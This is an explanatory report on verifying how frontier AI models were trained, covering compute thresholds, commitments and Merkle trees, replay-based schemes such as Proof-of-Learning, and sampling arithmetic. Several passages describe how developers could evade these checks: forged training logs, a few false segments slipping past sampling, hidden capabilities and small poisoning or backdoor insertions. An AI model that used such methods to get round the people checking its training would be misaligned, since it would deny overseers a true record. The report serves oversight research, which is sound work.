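# Proof of training at frontier scale: what it would take to verify a flagship AI model

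## What a proof of training is and why it is wanted

A proof of training is evidence that a particular training process produced a particular AI model. An outsider can check it without trusting the developer. The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines the most demanding version, in which the prover shows that it correctly trained one fixed model on one fixed dataset and reveals nothing else about either. As of late 2026, no public proof of this kind covers a training run anywhere near as large as those behind the leading commercial models.

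For those models, outsiders know only what the developer chooses to state about the training. Even the law relies on developers' statements. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and one trigger is the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

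Developers calculate their own training compute. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notification includes the provider's estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but neither route lets it check the developer's calculation. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, until it revoked the underlying executive order in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that both regimes relied on self-reporting and that no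 technical means of checking such reports exists.

Outside estimates are a weak substitute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch could easily calculate the compute where a developer had published the sizes of the model and its dataset. For many of the best-known models, it had to infer the compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knew. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6×10^25, so if that was an overestimate of average size, the model was actually below the legal threshold of 10^25. Epoch gave no number for eight of the 33 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

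### Who would use such a proof

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) makes the case for verification both when a government oversees companies inside its borders and when states check each other's compliance with an agreement. In both cases he treats the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The rules could limit total compute, the kind of data that goes into a model (such as code for exploiting security holes), or the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. Such rules are hard to verify because a permitted run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so they look the same from outside the data centre.

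Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapons material, and states eventually agreed to let international inspectors check which one was being made. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the opposite example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 with no verification regime. They conclude that the technical means for checking AI training must exist before states begin to negotiate.

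That conclusion is probably too strong. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also holds that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. But it finds, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology. For instance, inspectors could check a limit on the number of chips in a building by counting them. It is much harder to see how they could check a rule about what data a model was trained on, and a proof of training would be useful for that.

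*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a more peaceable use for proofs of training, which is to support results in scientific papers. A researcher who reports a high benchmark score may have trained on the test questions, knowingly or not. The only sure way for a sceptical reader to check is to repeat the training, which few can afford. Liu and Sharma would instead have the researcher supply the proof, since the researcher has every reason to want the result believed.

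### What happens in a training run

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and training changes them a little at a time. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the computer runs a batch of data through the model and measures how wrong the output is. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would change the error. Software called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights.

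A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the whole procedure. Suppose it predicts w × x, w is currently 2, and the training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 9.

- The forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6, so the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9.
- The backward pass gives a gradient of 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises.
- With a step size of 0.01, the optimizer moves w from 2 to 2.18, and the prediction improves from 6 to 6.54.

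Large runs do this to billions of weights at once, thousands or millions of times over. Liu and Sharma write one step as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's internal state, d for the batch of data, and f for the declared training procedure. Most schemes for proving training lean on this formula in one way or another. Anyone who has the inputs to a step can in principle compute its output, and the output of each step is an input to the next. A developer who lies about one step therefore has to make the lie fit the steps on either side. ("In principle" because ordinary GPU arithmetic does not always round the same way twice.)

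A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this chain. One checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The training transcript records the run's data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints.

### Hashes, commitments and a small Merkle tree

A developer will rarely want to give its transcript to an outsider, but the verifier needs some assurance that the developer cannot rewrite the transcript after learning which part the verifier will ask about. A hash function meets both needs. It turns a file of any size into a short value (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256), and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same value. The developer publishes the transcript's hash first. If it later shows the verifier the file, the verifier hashes the file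 again and checks that the two values match.

A published value of this kind is a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing it. If the data is easy to guess, a verifier could hash a guess and check it against the published value, so the prover must mix a secret random number into the data before hashing it.

If the commitment were a single hash of the entire dataset, the verifier would need the entire dataset to check any part of it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the pieces separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the Merkle root. In a toy example, four batches are represented by the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 25. The hash of each batch is the remainder when its number squared is divided by 97. Two hashes a and b are combined by taking the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 97.

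| Node | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 12² = 144 | 47 |
| Batch 2 | 7² = 49 | 49 |
| Batch 3 | 30² = 900 | 27 |
| Batch 4 | 25² = 625 | 43 |
| Batches 1 and 2 | 3×47 + 5×49 = 386 | 95 |
| Batches 3 and 4 | 3×27 + 5×43 = 296 | 5 |
| Root | 3×95 + 5×5 = 310 | 19 |

The prover publishes only the root, 19. Later the verifier asks for batch 3. The prover sends the batch, 30, and the two other hashes needed to compute the root: 43 for the neighbouring batch and 95 for the other half of the tree. The verifier computes 27, then 5, then 19, which matches the published root, without seeing the other three batches. If the prover had sent 31 as batch 3, the verifier would have computed 88, then 91, then 61, which does not match.

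The toy hash provides no security, because 30 and 67 both leave a remainder of 27 when squared and a cheat could substitute one for the other unnoticed. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and there is no known way to find such a pair. The method also scales well, since each check takes two extra hashes for four items and only about thirty, or roughly one kilobyte, for a billion.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish a single value before training starts, computed from a hash of the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of its dataset and its initial weights. This would stop the developer from changing any of them afterwards, but it would not show that the developer trained on that dataset, or trained at all.

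### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers judge a proof system by a few standard properties, which a classroom example illustrates. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them.

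If the colours differ, she is right every time. This property, that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds, is called completeness. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with some small, stated probability like this one. The proof is also zero-knowledge, because it teaches him nothing except that she can tell the balls apart. He never finds out which ball is red, and he knew every correct answer before she gave it, so he could have written out the whole exchange without her.

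Liu and Sharma define the first two properties precisely for training. Their protocol has perfect completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts with probability 1 if every recorded step follows the declared procedure and the final weights belong to the record. For soundness, they show that the verifier accepts a record containing at least k false steps with probability at most ε₁(k, c), where c denotes the settings of the check. A separate bound, ε₂(c), covers the case where a developer attaches an honest record of one run to a different model.

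The value of k matters because a check that will almost surely catch a developer who faked a tenth of the run may well miss one who slipped in a single bad step. Calling a scheme "sound" therefore tells the reader little unless the numbers are given.

The evidence can come from replay, a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation. In replay, someone reruns chosen steps from a saved checkpoint and compares the results with the record. A cryptographic proof is a mathematical object that takes a lot of computation to produce but little to check. In the version that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes as verifiable training, the proof covers the forward pass, backward pass and update of each step, rather than some property of the finished model. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software ran on it.

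Designers often plan for more than one of these. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively proposes evaluation in sealed-off computing environments, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. With either method, the verifier would check only a random sample of records that the prover had committed to in advance.

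### How large the runs are

Verifiers sample because frontier training runs are so large. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million for runs of its class. If each chip sustained 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, the run would have taken a little over two months. A verifier would need the same cluster for just as long to repeat it in full. Liu and Sharma tested their method on models of up to 2 billion weights, about one two-hundredth of Llama's size.

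Llama 3.1 is no longer especially large. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the model with the highest training compute to date, which Epoch AI estimated at 5×10^26 operations. Epoch still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run on a summary page from September 2026 or later. Epoch estimates on the same page that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so it seems odd for a record to stand for a year.

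The most likely explanation is that developers have stopped disclosing how much compute they use. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. The estimate is a guess based on power and chip figures, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how accurate it is.

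Any definition of "frontier scale" has to work with this patchy record. From here on, the term means training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run publicly known at the time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same threshold to count models "near the largest training run". Epoch also defines the frontier by rank, as the top ten models by training compute at release, but that requires compute figures for many models rather than just for the largest run.

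If Grok 4 is the reference point, frontier scale currently begins at 5×10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls just short of frontier scale. If some unpublished run has really reached 10^27 operations, a proof at the bottom of the frontier range would cover a run one-twentieth the size of the largest.

In this report, a "flagship model" is the most capable general-purpose model that a leading developer offers at a given time. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fit that description. They led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to the institute's *Publications* page. "Frontier scale" refers to the size of a training run, so a huge research model that its developer never releases can be frontier-scale without being a flagship.

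## The different claims a proof of training can establish

A "proof of training" could establish any of several claims, some much weaker than others. In the one-weight model from the previous section, training moved the weight from 2 to 2.18, using an example with x = 3 and a correct answer of 9. The developer could prove that a weight of 2.18 gives a squared error of about 6.05 on that example, but this would be true even if someone had simply typed in 2.18. A proof that 2.18 is the result of one declared training step, starting from 2 and using that example, would establish something about the weight's history.

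The table lists the main claims as relations. The developer has committed to the final weights θ and, where they appear, the starting weights θ₀ and the dataset D. For brevity, the table omits the optimizer's internal state.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Outcome certificate | The weights θ get the score v on the test data S: L(θ, S) = v |
| Process proof | Every step follows the declared procedure, θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, dᵢ), from θ₀ to θₙ = θ, and every batch dᵢ comes from D |
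| Dataset use | Every item of D appears in at least one step that led to θ |
| Compute of at least c | Some of the steps that led to θ add up to c operations or more |
| Compute of at most c | All the steps that led to θ add up to c operations or fewer |
| Absence | No step that led to θ is of the forbidden kind B |

### Proving a score

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, present what their title calls a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. What the system actually proves is a score. The protocol runs as follows:

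1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as the model's average error in predicting the next word, and the range of scores it will accept. The developer turns the architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and sends back a proof of the score.
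5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in range.

The order matters because a developer that saw the text before committing could train on it. For the same reason, the auditor would need fresh text to test the developer's next model.

The proof begins with the claimed score and works back through the model's layers. At each layer, the auditor's random challenges reduce a claim about the layer's output to a claim about its input and another about its weights. The auditor checks the claims about weights against the commitment, and the last claim about the input against the text. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false score passing at roughly 1 in 2^127.

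The proof covers a single forward pass and leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long the developer trained the model. For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the reported proving time on one Nvidia A100 chip is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once per checkpoint, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models.

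Liang and colleagues estimated these times without timing complete proofs. They timed each type of operation separately, on synthetic tensors (arrays of made-up numbers with the right dimensions), and added up the results according to how often each model uses the operation. In the comparison that includes the 13-billion-weight model, they also interpolated some of the figures. The totals are a reasonable guide to how long a proof would take, but they do not certify any trained model. 512 tokens is only about a page of text. If a benchmark had 1,000 questions of that length and each needed its own proof, one chip would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

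The commitment may matter more at frontier scale. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of weights, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion. At that rate, committing to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take one A100 about 14 to 16 hours.

Proving a model's test score can still be useful. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which extra training on biomedical text cut a model's loss (its average prediction error) on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor checking a claim of biomedical expertise could accept any loss below, say, 1.1. But the same training raised the loss on the model's original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, and an auditor who tested only biomedical text would miss this.

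Governments may want certified scores too. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, a treaty that limited capabilities would need attested capability evaluations more than any other verification tool. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the developer may have trained it to fail the test. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note that developers can hide capabilities from audits that examine only a model's behaviour. They argue that auditors could choose better tests if they knew what the model had trained on. An outcome certificate cannot provide that information. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety.

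### Proving where the weights came from

A process proof has to rule out every false history of the weights. Choi and colleagues split this into two conditions. "Faithfulness" means the verifier can detect a sequence of checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced. "Uniqueness" means the developer cannot find a different dataset that would also produce the same weights.

Uniqueness is hard to achieve. The crudest way to break it is to declare the finished weights as the starting point, which leaves no training to explain. A subtler way is to swap the data. In the one-weight model, the example x = 3 with answer 9 gave a gradient of −18. The example x = 1 with answer 11 gives 2 × (2 − 11) × 1, which is also −18, so it moves the weight from 2 to 2.18 as well. A verifier who repeats the step with the false example will get exactly the recorded result.

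Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, forged training logs for real neural networks to show that a developer could plausibly deny having trained on a particular item. For each step that had used the item, they searched for a batch without it that gave nearly the same gradient, and wrote that batch into the log instead. The replay check allowed for small numerical differences, and forged logs passed it for at least 98.8 per cent of the items in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items, which had no good substitutes. But its success on most items means that passing such a check does not prove an item was absent from training.

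These substitutions work only if the developer already knows the weights when it picks the false data. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer compute a random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, then derive the starting weights θ₀ and the order of the data from that seed. If the developer changes even one character in the dataset, it gets different starting weights and an unrelated order. Choi and colleagues say that this defeats the forgeries of Kong and colleagues, though they do not claim that their protocol is provably secure. A process proof is therefore much stronger if the dataset determines θ₀ and the order of the batches than if the developer can choose them.

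### Proving that a dataset was used

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to link a model to a dataset without proving every training step. In their example, a hospital signs a description of its dataset, which includes a commitment to the contents. An AI provider then fine-tunes an existing model on the data, meaning that it trains the model further for a special purpose. When a user asks the model a question, the provider attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the answer. It covers four facts:

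- The hospital's signature on the description is valid.
- The committed change in each layer's weights equals the new weights minus the old ones.
- The provider has correctly multiplied that change by a "challenge vector", a list of numbers derived from secret random values that it used in committing to the description and signature.
- A hash ties the committed description to the user's question and the model's answer.

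None of these facts involves training. Suppose a layer's weights are (2, 5) before the claimed fine-tuning and (3, 3) afterwards, so the change is (1, −2). If the challenge vector is (4, 7), the product is 1 × 4 + (−2) × 7 = −10. The provider can prove that the subtraction and multiplication are correct whether it trained on the hospital's records, trained on novels or did no training.

Namazi and colleagues nevertheless claim a statistical guarantee that the model must have been exposed to the dataset. Their formal security proof does not support this, because its definition of soundness counts a provider as cheating only if the provider's proof contains a signature on a description that the hospital never signed. The definition does not cover a provider that holds a properly signed dataset but trains on something else. The provider's proof also leaves out the forward pass, so it does not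 show that the model produced the answer.

ZKPROV's speed is unclear. Namazi and colleagues tested it with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and report proving times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, but they give 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems. They also give the same three proving times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, which looks like a mistake.

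Data owners sometimes want to prove, without the developer's help, that a model was trained on their work. They usually use a membership inference attack, which looks for signs in a model's outputs that a text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot give convincing evidence. To know how often the test raises a false alarm, the owner would have to try it on otherwise identical models trained without the text, and nobody can retrain a large commercial model for this purpose. The objection also applies to Liang and colleagues' suggestion that an auditor could use a certified low loss on one text as a sign that the developer trained on it, because the certificate would not establish why the loss was low.

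Planting evidence in advance works better. A data owner can pick one random string out of a million possible ones and hide it in a published document. A model that was not trained on the document would have only a one-in-a-million chance of assigning that string a higher probability than all the others. Zhang and colleagues accept tests on these planted strings, called canaries, as sound evidence, along with watermarked data and the extraction of training text from the model.

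### Which claims follow from which

A process proof supports several of the other claims. If the batches cover all of D, the proof shows that the dataset was used. The verifier can also add up the operations in the proven steps to get a minimum for the compute that went into the weights, though someone other than the developer may have supplied that compute. A process proof does not establish a score, because a recipe can be followed correctly and still produce a poor model. An outcome certificate for the same committed weights would establish the score.

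An outcome certificate does not establish any of the claims about training history. The developer might have reached the same score with different data or less compute, or by copying a competitor's weights. Similarly, proof that a developer used one dataset does not show what else the developer used.

A process proof that starts from random weights also partly establishes a maximum for the compute used. It accounts for every change between the random start and the finished model, so the developer could not have added extra training in between. However, compute used outside this sequence of changes can still contribute to the model.

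### Why "at most" and "did not occur" are harder

A developer can prove that training took at least 10^25 operations by showing 10^25 of them. Proving that it took no more than that requires evidence that there were no other operations, which a proof about the declared steps can't provide. For example, a developer could secretly train a much larger model and use it to generate training data for a smaller one. The process proof for the smaller model can be correct and still omit most of the compute behind it. Whether this breaks a rule depends on how the rule counts compute. A limit on everything a developer trains is even harder to check because the developer could keep a second model secret, so the verifier would need evidence about all of the developer's hardware.

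Regulators mostly need the harder kind of claim. A developer that wants to avoid the EU's extra duties has to show that it stayed below the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which also specify a compute threshold. Proof of a minimum is more useful to a customer who suspects a developer has exaggerated its training.

Choi and colleagues found the same imbalance in experiments with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Models briefly remember the text they have just trained on, so a verifier can test a checkpoint for memory of the declared data. By testing 1 per cent of the data, the verifier could find signs of skipped training even when the developer had left out only 5 per cent of a segment. The test could not detect additions, even when a segment contained 50 per cent more data than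 declared, because the verifier did not know which text to test for. Repeating the segment's training did expose the addition, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape their defences.

Sampling further weakens claims that something did not occur during training. If a verifier replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent, a developer has about a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping detection after falsifying 500 steps, but a 99 per cent chance after falsifying one. A single falsified step hardly matters to someone checking whether a developer used a large dataset, but it is enough to make a claim of absence false. Liu and Sharma replayed 1 per cent of steps and caught nearly all data changes large enough to poison a model, but they had spread the changes evenly over the run.

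Their system also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was absent from the recorded run by comparing hashes of text fragments, so a paraphrased test question would presumably go unnoticed. Checking a broader rule, such as a ban on training with code for exploiting security holes, would require a test that can classify every item in the dataset. A ban on reinforcement learning would be easier to check against a proven run, because the declared procedure shows which method the developer used.

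### One sentence, six claims

An invented model card contains the sentence: "We trained MedBase on licensed medical text, using 10^24 operations, and it performs well on clinical questions." The versions of this sentence below use C for the commitment to the weights and R for the Merkle root of the dataset. None of these versions establishes that the text was licensed, although the licensor could sign R, much as the hospital does in ZKPROV.

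- Outcome: "The weights behind C have an average loss below 1.1 on 200 clinical passages that the auditor chose after we published C."
- Process: "Our published procedure produces the weights behind C from the dataset behind R, with starting weights and a data order computed from R."
- Dataset use: "Every document behind R appeared in at least one step of the training that led to C."
- Compute, at least: "The training that led to C took 10^24 operations or more."
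- Compute, at most: "The training that led to C took 10^24 operations or fewer, including the training of any other model whose weights or output we used."
- Absence: "No document from outside R entered the training that led to C, or the training of any other model whose weights or output we used."

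## Recording a training run and replaying parts of it

A developer can support the process version of the MedBase claim by recording the training run and letting a verifier repeat parts of it. If the repeated parts produce the results in the record, the verifier gains some confidence in the rest. Researchers worked out most of this method in 2021 and 2023, on models that are tiny by today's standards.

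### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme for settling disputes over who owns a stolen model and for catching hired computers that return made-up results. In both cases the cheat is trying to save computation, so the scheme aims to make forging a training record take at least as much computation as real training. It isn't designed to stop a developer who is willing to use extra computation to hide what a model learned from.

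During training, the prover saves:

- the weights, once every k steps;
- a list of the training items in each batch, with a hash of their contents;
- the settings for each step, such as the step size.

The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish the signature with a timestamp. The verifier then works through the record as follows:

1. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the prover claims they were random, the verifier applies a statistical test of whether they look random. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
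2. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the verifier picks the largest moves. It loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded batches and settings.
4. The verifier measures the distance between its own result and the later checkpoint in the record. If any distance exceeds a threshold δ, it rejects the proof.

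Suppose a model has two weights, recorded as moving from (2, 5) to (2.18, 4.90). The verifier repeats the steps and gets (2.181, 4.899). The straight-line distance between the two results is about 0.0014, so the segment passes if δ is 0.01. If the recorded result had been (2.30, 5.10), the distance would have been about 0.23 and the segment would have failed.

The threshold is there because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Jia and colleagues measured the effect by training two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on sets of 50,000 small photographs for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. They defined the error as the distance between the repeated and original models, scaled so that 1 was the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating a single step of the ResNet-20 run gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same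 starting weights and data order, gave 0.955. An honest repeat of the whole run was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, so the verifier has to restart from saved checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about once an epoch kept the error well below 1.

The verifier looks at the largest moves because a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump at the join. In tests of such records, the jump was much larger than any real training step, so checking the single largest move in each epoch would have exposed it. A verifier who picked the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, cites Proof-of-Learning as a direct precedent for using such signals to choose what to replay.

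As Choi and colleagues note, however, later work showed that early schemes could accept false records.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues set themselves a harder problem in 2023. Their scheme is meant to resist any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, including one who spends more on the forgery than on the original run. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the data order, by computing it as

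s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

where H is a hash function, the d's are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The choice of r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A verifier who has only the hashes can recompute the seed. The last items in the data order stay out of training and serve as a validation set, which is unseen text for comparison, so the developer cannot choose that either.

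The developer must have the complete dataset before training starts, or at least have each large instalment before training on it. This rules out reinforcement learning, because its training data does not exist in advance.

The second part of the scheme, which needs no replay, is the test for text that the model has just trained on and still briefly remembers. Choi and colleagues measure this temporary overfitting as

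M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

for a passage d and a checkpoint W. Suppose that before a segment of training the model's average validation loss is 3.25 and its loss on one of the segment's passages is 3.24, so M is 0.01. After the segment the losses are 3.20 and 3.00, so M is 0.20. The jump of 0.19 suggests that the model trained on the passage during that segment.

One passage is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. To check the order of the data, it counts how many passages from the declared segment show a bigger jump than the median passage in the whole training set. If the declared order is false, each passage has an even chance of exceeding the median, so 15 or more out of 20 would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

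A similar count limits how much data the developer could have skipped. Skipped passages behave like validation text, so about 10 per cent of them will have jumps in the lowest tenth of the validation set. Passages the model has trained on rarely fall that low. If only 0.5 per cent of the declared passages fall that low, the developer can have skipped at most about 5 per cent of the segment (0.5 per cent divided by 10 per cent).

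Choi and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The overfitting was visible in all the models and clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the optimizer takes smaller steps, but remained clear in the largest model. The limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-weight model but worked for the others.

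These results are encouraging for larger models, but a model with 1 billion weights is far smaller than frontier models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides more recent support. It reports that language models retain detectable traces of the order in which they saw their pre-training data, even in the text they generate.

Because the overfitting test misses undeclared text, Choi and colleagues combine it with replay. The verifier replays suspicious segments, including any where the weights moved unusually far, along with some chosen at random. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to a segment of web text, the weights moved far enough to flag the segment, and replay confirmed the change.

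Choi and colleagues estimate that the verifier needs 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training. That figure covers four loss measurements, each on 1 per cent of the data and each using a third of the compute needed to train on it. It excludes replay, which adds 5.6 per cent for each segment repeated in an 18-segment run.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

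1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1 per cent, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one segment that fails. This chance does not depend on the length of the run. Sampling is therefore attractive for very large runs, since the same 300 checks cover 3 per cent of a run with 10,000 segments but only 0.03 per cent of a run with a million.

Problems arise when f is small. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and divides the run into 10,000 segments of a billion tokens each.

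| False segments | Text in those segments | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion tokens | 3% |
| 10 | 10 billion tokens | 26% |
| 30 | 30 billion tokens | 59% |
| 100 | 100 billion tokens | 95% |

Ten false segments would contain more text than Choi and colleagues used to train GPT-2, and the verifier would probably miss all ten. If only one segment were false, the verifier would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

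If 300 checks find no problems, the result therefore supports a claim such as "at least 99 per cent of the segments are genuine". It does not show that the developer left out a particular book, a set of test questions or a few thousand examples of malicious code. Choi and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

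Small amounts of data can matter a great deal. Liu and Sharma cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), whose title states its finding. If 200 documents are enough to poison a model and they are scattered over 200 of the 10,000 segments, 300 checks will almost certainly hit at least one of them. If all 200 are in the same segment, the chance is 3 per cent. Replaying the segments where the weights changed most improves these odds only if the poisoned documents move the weights noticeably.

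Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on very small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They faked 10, 30 or 50 per cent of a run and checked ten random segments. The formula predicts that at most 35, 3 and 0.1 per cent of such runs will pass. Depending on the type of network, 31 to 49 per cent passed at the lowest level of faking, 2 to 4 per cent at the middle level and none at the highest.

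The 49 per cent is 22 of 45 runs, and 21 of those escaped detection by chance because none of the ten checks landed on a fake segment. In the other run, a check landed on a partly fake segment, but the distance threshold was loose enough for it to pass. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier replays it, and this case shows that it may not. For a single altered segment, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of detection in their runs.

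They also tried to detect faked runs without replay, by looking for oddities in the statistics the trainer reported for each step. None of their three detectors could distinguish faked runs from honest ones much better than chance.

The arithmetic depends on two further conditions. The developer must commit to the whole record before it can learn which segments the verifier will check. Each segment must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the final segment must end at the model in question. The verifier can check all these connections by comparing hashes, which takes little compute.

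### Storing the record

Shorter segments take less computation to replay but require more checkpoints. Each checkpoint also has to contain more than the weights, because most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and a verifier cannot continue the run correctly without them. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent replay scheme, therefore commits to both the weights and the optimizer's state at the end of each segment. It lets whoever deploys it choose the segment length.

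A checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 4.9 terabytes if it stores the weights and two running averages at four bytes per number. That is six times the size of the weights-only checkpoint described earlier.

| Checkpoints saved | Storage (petabytes) | Share of the run repeated in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 486 | 0.3% |

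Going by the cost estimates for a run of Llama's class, repeating 3 per cent would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million. That seems affordable for a government or a large customer, but 49 petabytes is an awkward amount of data to keep for one model. (A later proposal cuts the cost of checking by sampling individual entries within a step.)

The developer can delete most of the checkpoints if it learns early which ones the verifier wants. In the design by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of each epoch's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the other checkpoints. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their experiments, although they simulated the commitments rather than building them. The draws must not reveal anything about later draws, so they suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability. For the Llama-sized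 example, the starting checkpoints of 300 segments would take about 1.5 petabytes.

Jia and colleagues had decided against Merkle trees because a verifier's replayed weights never match the original exactly and so produce a different hash. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the hash only to confirm that the trainer has handed over the checkpoint it committed to. The verifier then measures the distance between that checkpoint's weights and its own replayed weights.

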